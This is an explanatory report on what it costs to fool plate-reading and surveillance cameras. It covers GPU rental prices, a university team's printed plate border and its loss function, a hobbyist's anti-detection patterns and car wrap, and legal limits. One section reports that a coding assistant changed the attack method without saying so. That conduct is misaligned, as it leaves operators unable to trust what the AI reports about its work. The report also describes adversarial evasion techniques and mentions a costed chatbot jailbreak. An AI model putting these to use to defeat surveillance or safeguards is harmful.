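In mid-October 2026, customers of specialised cloud companies paid about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Older and smaller GPUs cost much less. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists the A100, from the generation before the H100, for as little as 53 cents an hour on 14 November. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, gives 1.92 yuan an hour for the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.

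| GPU | Price per hour | Hours for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, Chinese platform (at 7 yuan to the dollar) | $0.27 | 365 |
| A100, cheapest listing | $0.53 | 187 |
| H100, price customers paid | $2.74 | 36 |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | 28 |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | 10 |

The lowest listed prices may be misleading. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has shown an H100 at 16 cents an hour, about a seventeenth of what customers were paying. That listing may be a mistake, or it may be for a machine that its owner can take back at any moment.

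Rents have also been rising, although hardware normally loses value with age. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which prices had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the H200. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that one provider, Nebius, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

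This matters less to an attacker than to an AI company. The illustrative patch against ten detectors took 5.3 hours at the faster speed, so $100 would pay for nearly seven attempts on an H100 at $2.74 an hour. At the slower speed, one attempt would take about a week and cost $490 on the H100, or $95 on the cheapest A100 if it ran as fast as the H100.

### A plate border for under $100

The plate border needed far less computing than that. Kalidasu and Ganapathy ran their program over 240 pictures 100 times, or 24,000 pictures. If each picture took 10<sup>11</sup> operations, the figure assumed for one detector in the ensemble example, and the GPU ran at the slower speed, computing one border would take 40 minutes and cost less than $2.

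The two researchers excluded the cost of evaluation from their $100 limit. To evaluate the finished borders, they photographed them from a camera drone and with a phone, at distances of up to 50 feet, in sunlight, at dusk and at night. The limit can't have included wages either, since three hours of labelling at $45 an hour would have cost $135.

The border attacks both stages of fast-alpr at once, the detector that draws a box around the plate and the second model that reads the characters inside the box. The program does this by minimising

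$$L=\frac{L_{\text{det}}+L_{\text{OCR}}}{2}+2.5\,L_{\text{TV}}$$

*L*<sub>det</sub> is the overlap between the detector's box and the outline of the whole border, divided by the detector's confidence, with a minus sign in front. If the overlap is 0.8 and the confidence is 0.8, *L*<sub>det</sub> is −1, and if the confidence drops to 0.4, it is −2. The program can therefore lower *L*<sub>det</sub> by reducing the detector's confidence and by stretching its box over the border, so that the border's colours reach the second model. *L*<sub>OCR</sub> is lower when the second model reads the number the attacker wants. For the border that only had to prevent correct readings, this was a random number. *L*<sub>TV</sub> penalises abrupt colour changes, which makes the border easier to print.

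| Test | Fall in correct readings, disruption border | Chosen false number, impersonation border |
|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 49% | 14% |
| Best lighting | 60% (full sun) | 18% (dusk) |
| Pasted into photographs digitally | 73% | 16% |

The impersonation border also cut correct readings by 40 per cent in the physical tests, so a driver who tried for a false number would lose only some of the protection against a correct reading.

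The disruption border failed at night because it was designed to make the program's box settle on the border, which helped the detector find the plate. Once the detector had found it, the characters were easy to read, because the camera's flash made the plate's reflective surface shine against the dark background. With the border, failed detections fell by 44 per cent and fast-alpr read the plate correctly more often. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think printing the border on reflective sheeting would fix this, but they didn't try it.

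The researchers found some evidence that the border works on detectors other than the one they optimised it against. That detector often missed distant plates even without a border, so they used a larger version of it for the outdoor tests at different horizontal angles. The disruption border lowered the smaller detector's confidence by 21 per cent and the larger one's by 14 per cent. However, the two detectors belong to the same family, so the results are little guide to how the border would affect a plate reader from another company.

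Staying within the law may have made the attack much weaker. Kalidasu and Ganapathy compare it with an earlier attack that used an electronic device to shine spots of light on the plate and produced the chosen false number in 91 per cent of physical tests. Texas explicitly forbids illuminated devices that interfere with reading a plate. However, the earlier attack had a different target and was tested under different conditions, so the gap between 91 and 14 per cent isn't due to legal limits alone.

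### What the coding assistants contributed

Kalidasu and Ganapathy used ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet as coding assistants to test the claim that language models make attackers with few resources more capable, for which they cite a 2025 threat report by Anthropic. In one prompt, they simply asked for a script that would let a person mark the corners of each plate.

The two ideas the assistants proposed were well known in computer vision, but both made the attack more effective. When the researchers removed the correction for perspective, correct readings roughly doubled and the chosen false number appeared 70 per cent less often. Removing the penalty on abrupt colour changes also roughly doubled correct readings.

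One assistant also changed the method without reporting it. It spread 1 per cent of the target probability evenly over all possible characters, a standard way to keep the numbers in training from becoming extreme. The change probably helped, but an operator who can't read the code wouldn't notice a harmful change either, and might conclude that the target couldn't be fooled.

The two operators are researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who simulated a less able attacker by limiting their money, their data and their own coding. They couldn't set aside their expertise, however. They held back a fifth of the pictures to check that the border hadn't merely adapted to the rest, compared versions with and without each idea, and worked out why the border had failed under the flash. A beginner could ask an assistant to do all this, but would first have to know that it was needed.

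### Thirty-one million tests from home

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, created noRecognition, a project that generates patterns for clothes and cars that are supposed to stop surveillance software from noticing the wearer or the vehicle. TechSpot reports that he spent a year on it at home, beginning with a small test lab for beating one open-source detector at a time. He then used reinforcement learning to train a model that makes a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still finds the object underneath.

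Swearingen counts 31.7 million tests, or about one a second for a year. Renting one GPU for that year at 53 cents an hour would cost about $4,700. The tests alone may have cost much less, since a modern GPU can run many pictures a second through a small detector, though training the pattern generator would add some cost. Ten hours a week of his time at $45 an hour would be worth about $23,000 over the year. Even in a project with tens of millions of tests, labor probably costs more than computing.

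TechSpot says the generator has produced patterns that defeat all 11 of the detection algorithms Swearingen tested, including software used in systems associated with Flock Safety's plate readers and Axon's police body cameras, but this doesn't mean that one pattern defeats all 11. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he said that beating a single model was "a solved problem" for him and that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many models. Ensemble attacks have the same aim and run into the same difficulty. A separate pattern for each detector isn't much use to someone who walks past cameras of unknown make.

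Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the project's best pattern went undetected in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7 per cent, against a detector extracted from an installed camera. The project also reports 90 per cent against YOLOv5. All the tests were digital, with simulated printing and photography, and assumed full access to the models' weights.

A success rate of 62 per cent per picture offers little protection from a camera that takes many. Hackers who took down a Flock camera and copied its data found that it takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs whenever something moves into view, according to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026). Even if those photographs gave the detector only five independent chances to spot the wearer, the wearer would escape detection in all five only 9 per cent of the time.

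hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand account of Swearingen's research pages by an amateur radio site, describes a sensible check. Any garment hides part of the body, which by itself makes a person harder to detect. The project therefore compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size and counts only the difference. If the black garment went undetected 10 per cent of the time and the pattern 65 per cent, the pattern would get credit for 55 points.

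According to the same account, five of the 11 models find people, four find faces and two match faces to identities. If that is right, none is a dedicated plate or vehicle detector. General detectors such as YOLOv8 can also find cars, but a score for hiding a person in a sweatshirt does not indicate how well a pattern hides a car.

### The wrapped Yaris

Swearingen gave his best-known demonstration on 7 August 2026 at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. He and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera filmed the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said this proved the pattern worked, but that the wheels had been a challenge.

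Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* noted that this was one test on one camera, without an independent audit or published raw logs. A later Carscoops report on Donut Media's tests made the result look weaker. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90 per cent confidence. It still detected the car with a wrap over the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows.

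Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with any opaque sheet might work. A test like the black garment check, with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, would show whether it does, but Carscoops doesn't mention one. Without it, we can't tell how much of the final success came from the 31 million tests and how much from hiding the glass.

The bodywork wrap failed on the road until the windows were no longer visible, even though it had an easier target than the patterns tested digitally. In the digital tests that Assodigitale describes, a pattern succeeded only if the detector's confidence fell below 0.25. According to Swearingen, the Flock camera doesn't save a picture unless its confidence that it has a car is at least 75 per cent, so the wrap only had to bring confidence below that level.

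It would also take many runs to establish a success rate, because these cameras make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. A single miss could be due to the attack or to a fault such as a full disk. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* says that the town of Roseville, California, reported correct plate readings only 29 per cent of the time. The camera that the hackers took down had logged some 27,000 storage errors in about three weeks.

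### Selling the patterns

Swearingen, who paid for the search, is now selling the results. He asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised more than $40,000, which he plans to spend on fabric, cameras and computing. He offers neck gaiters, T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and patches in runs of 50.

Each buyer gets their own pattern instead of a shared patch, so a camera company can't simply search its pictures for one known design. Most of the creation cost is in the generator, which TechSpot reports now makes a new pattern every minute, so another design costs almost nothing. Swearingen also keeps his strongest patterns private so that companies can't train their models on them, but anyone who wears a pattern in front of a camera gives the operator a picture of it.

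Secrecy also makes the product hard for buyers to judge. They can run a rough check at home, as the Mozilla Foundation did for other brands in its *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. Mozilla's tester set a consumer security camera to send an alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in each garment. This test would reveal a pattern that doesn't work at all, but street cameras may run quite different software from a home camera.

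Yelo Pomelo, which sells products with patterns meant to confuse recognition software, told Mozilla it had made 3,400 sales on the marketplace Etsy in six years, though some were of other products. This is some evidence that ready-made patterns reach ordinary people, but it doesn't show that criminals use them. Most buyers presumably want privacy or a conversation piece.

### Stickers, frames and smart glass

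In 2025 the YouTuber Benn Jordan designed a transparent sticker with dark specks for his licence plate. People could still read the plate, but plate-reading software either misread the number or failed to find a plate, depending on the pattern, according to Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras*. He published the code. He also built a plate reader for $250 from a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer), an AI accelerator board and YOLO software, and claimed it was much more accurate than anything sold to the police.

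Whether or not that is true, Jordan's home-made reader lets one person try hundreds of patterns in private and see the result each time, though the results show only how his own reader responds. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* names YOLOv8 and OpenALPR as systems his patterns were designed to confuse, but neither account gives a success rate. Jordan also suggested putting a pattern on the plate holder and leaving the plate itself clear, much as Kalidasu and Ganapathy later did.

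Max Harari's Scarecrow system is a version of that idea that takes little effort to use. The driver supplies a photograph of the plate, and the software computes a grey pattern for a 3D-printed frame. According to The Blaze (2026), Harari claims that the frame cuts a detector's confidence from 0.84 to zero, but he hasn't tested it on a real Flock camera. The claim needs independent testing, because the Texas border lowered the confidence of the detector it was made for by only 23 per cent, even when pasted in digitally. If Scarecrow did work, custom patches would no longer cost much more than copied ones, because each driver would only have to pay for some plastic.

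Drivers can also evade plate-reading cameras without machine learning. Jalopnik's *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* describes a hobby device by the YouTuber Studio Hotrods that puts a pane of smart glass over the plate. A small computer with satellite positioning and a map of camera locations turns the glass opaque just as the car passes a camera. The device needs no model weights, gradients or substitute models, and a software update won't help a camera read a plate behind opaque glass. But it depends on an up-to-date map, and a police officer looking at the plate when the glass turns opaque will see it disappear.

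Simple products can fail too. According to Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*, a driver in Queens, New York, paid $56 for two pieces of film meant to hide a license plate from cameras, and got a ticket after the police found the film. The seller conceded that some modern cameras might still pick up the plate's details.

### What the prices include

The table compares some of these prices with the prices of two other kinds of attack: Carlini and colleagues' theft of a language model's last layer, and Timm and colleagues' jailbreak search.

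| Demonstration | Price | Access it assumed | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed plate border, 2026 | Under $100 | Weights of an open-source plate reader | Labour and evaluation |
| Last layer of two OpenAI models, 2024 | Under $20 | Paid queries | The research behind the method |
| Universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 by random search, 2026 | $58 (estimate) | Paid queries and a finished toolkit | Building the toolkit |
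| Jordan's home-made plate reader, 2025 | $250 | None | Labour |
| Film to hide a plate, 2025 | $56 | None | The ticket |

Forty hours of work at $45 an hour would add $1,800 to any row, several times the largest price in the table. A hobbyist may not count those hours as a cost, which is one reason people working for fun or out of principle can attempt things that a criminal seeking profit would not. Swearingen says he began his project after feeling uneasy about cameras at a protest. A thief trying to avoid one camera would have little reason to spend a year on 31 million tests, as he did, because a stolen plate would work.

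The table also shows that price is a poor predictor of success. The film cost more than half of what the plate border could have cost, but even its seller wouldn't promise that it would defeat every camera. The border worked because its makers had the exact model they wanted to fool.

### Getting hold of the real model

For a commercial plate reader, that model is the hardest thing for an individual to get. The teardown of the Flock camera suggests that stealing a camera would provide only part of the system. The camera's own software finds vehicles, people and plates and crops each picture to the relevant part. The camera then sends the cropped pictures to Flock's servers, which read the plate number and identify the vehicle.

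Someone with a stolen camera might therefore extract the detector and attack it with gradients, as Swearingen did with a detector from a real camera. The model that reads the characters would still be on the company's servers, so an attack like the Texas border, which used the weights of both models, would need a substitute for it. Taking the camera is also a crime. Flock responded to the teardown by saying that removing or tampering with its cameras without permission is illegal, and that the group had not used the company's channel for reporting weaknesses.

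### Testing, and keeping up with changes

Unlike a passing driver, Donut Media's team could see the camera's confidence readout, which is how they discovered that the bodywork wrap wasn't enough. Without such a readout, Swearingen's customers would have no way to tell whether a wrap worked.

Daylight tests also leave out the camera's ability to record in infrared. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* reports that cameras in a Missouri town kept recording through the black rubbish bags that officials had put over them. They caught mostly headlights and taillights, but also a few plates. A pattern printed in visible colours may look quite different in infrared, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy left infrared cameras for future work.

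Fooling the plate reader every time might still not hide the car. Flock says its cameras also record make, colour and body type, and can generate leads from limited information. A car with a computer-generated border around its plate, or a wrap like the one on the Yaris, is easier to recognise than an ordinary car, both for software trained on it and for a police officer with a description.

Flock's plate-reading model runs on its servers, so the company can replace it for every camera at once without sending anyone to the roadside. An attacker who works alone then has to notice the change, get a copy of the new model or a substitute, and repeat the work. Swearingen's generator would make the computing quick, but he would still need the new detector's weights, and each customer would need a new shirt.

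### Legal protection

Companies can hire lawyers or get permission before they test a security product. An individual usually bears the legal risk alone, and that risk depends heavily on where the pattern is placed. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas based on cases about ordinary licence plate frames. In one, *United States v. Granado*, the court held that a frame is not an "insignia" of the kind the statute bans. In other cases, courts held that a frame is illegal if it covers any part of the plate's text, so the pair mounted their poster behind the plate.

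That reasoning doesn't apply to a sticker or a cover. Jalopnik reports that every American state restricts plate covers and that eight ban them outright, including Illinois, where Studio Hotrods had registered the car with the smart glass. According to the title of a video that givemeethekeys shared online, *Benn Jordan's flock camera jammer will send you to jail in Florida*, Jordan's device now carries a risk of jail in that state. Such a law might also cover a border that never touches the plate, depending on its exact wording, and a hobbyist may have to go to court to find out.

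Wrapping the car leaves the number plate unaltered but raises other legal problems. Cluley thinks it remains to be seen whether a wrap made to fool surveillance software might become an offence. Centrum.cz found no direct ban on such wraps in Czech law, but owners there must register a change of colour within ten days, and the front side windows must let through 70 per cent of the light. In the Carscoops report, the camera missed the Yaris only when its windows were covered, so a Czech driver could not legally take that version on the road.
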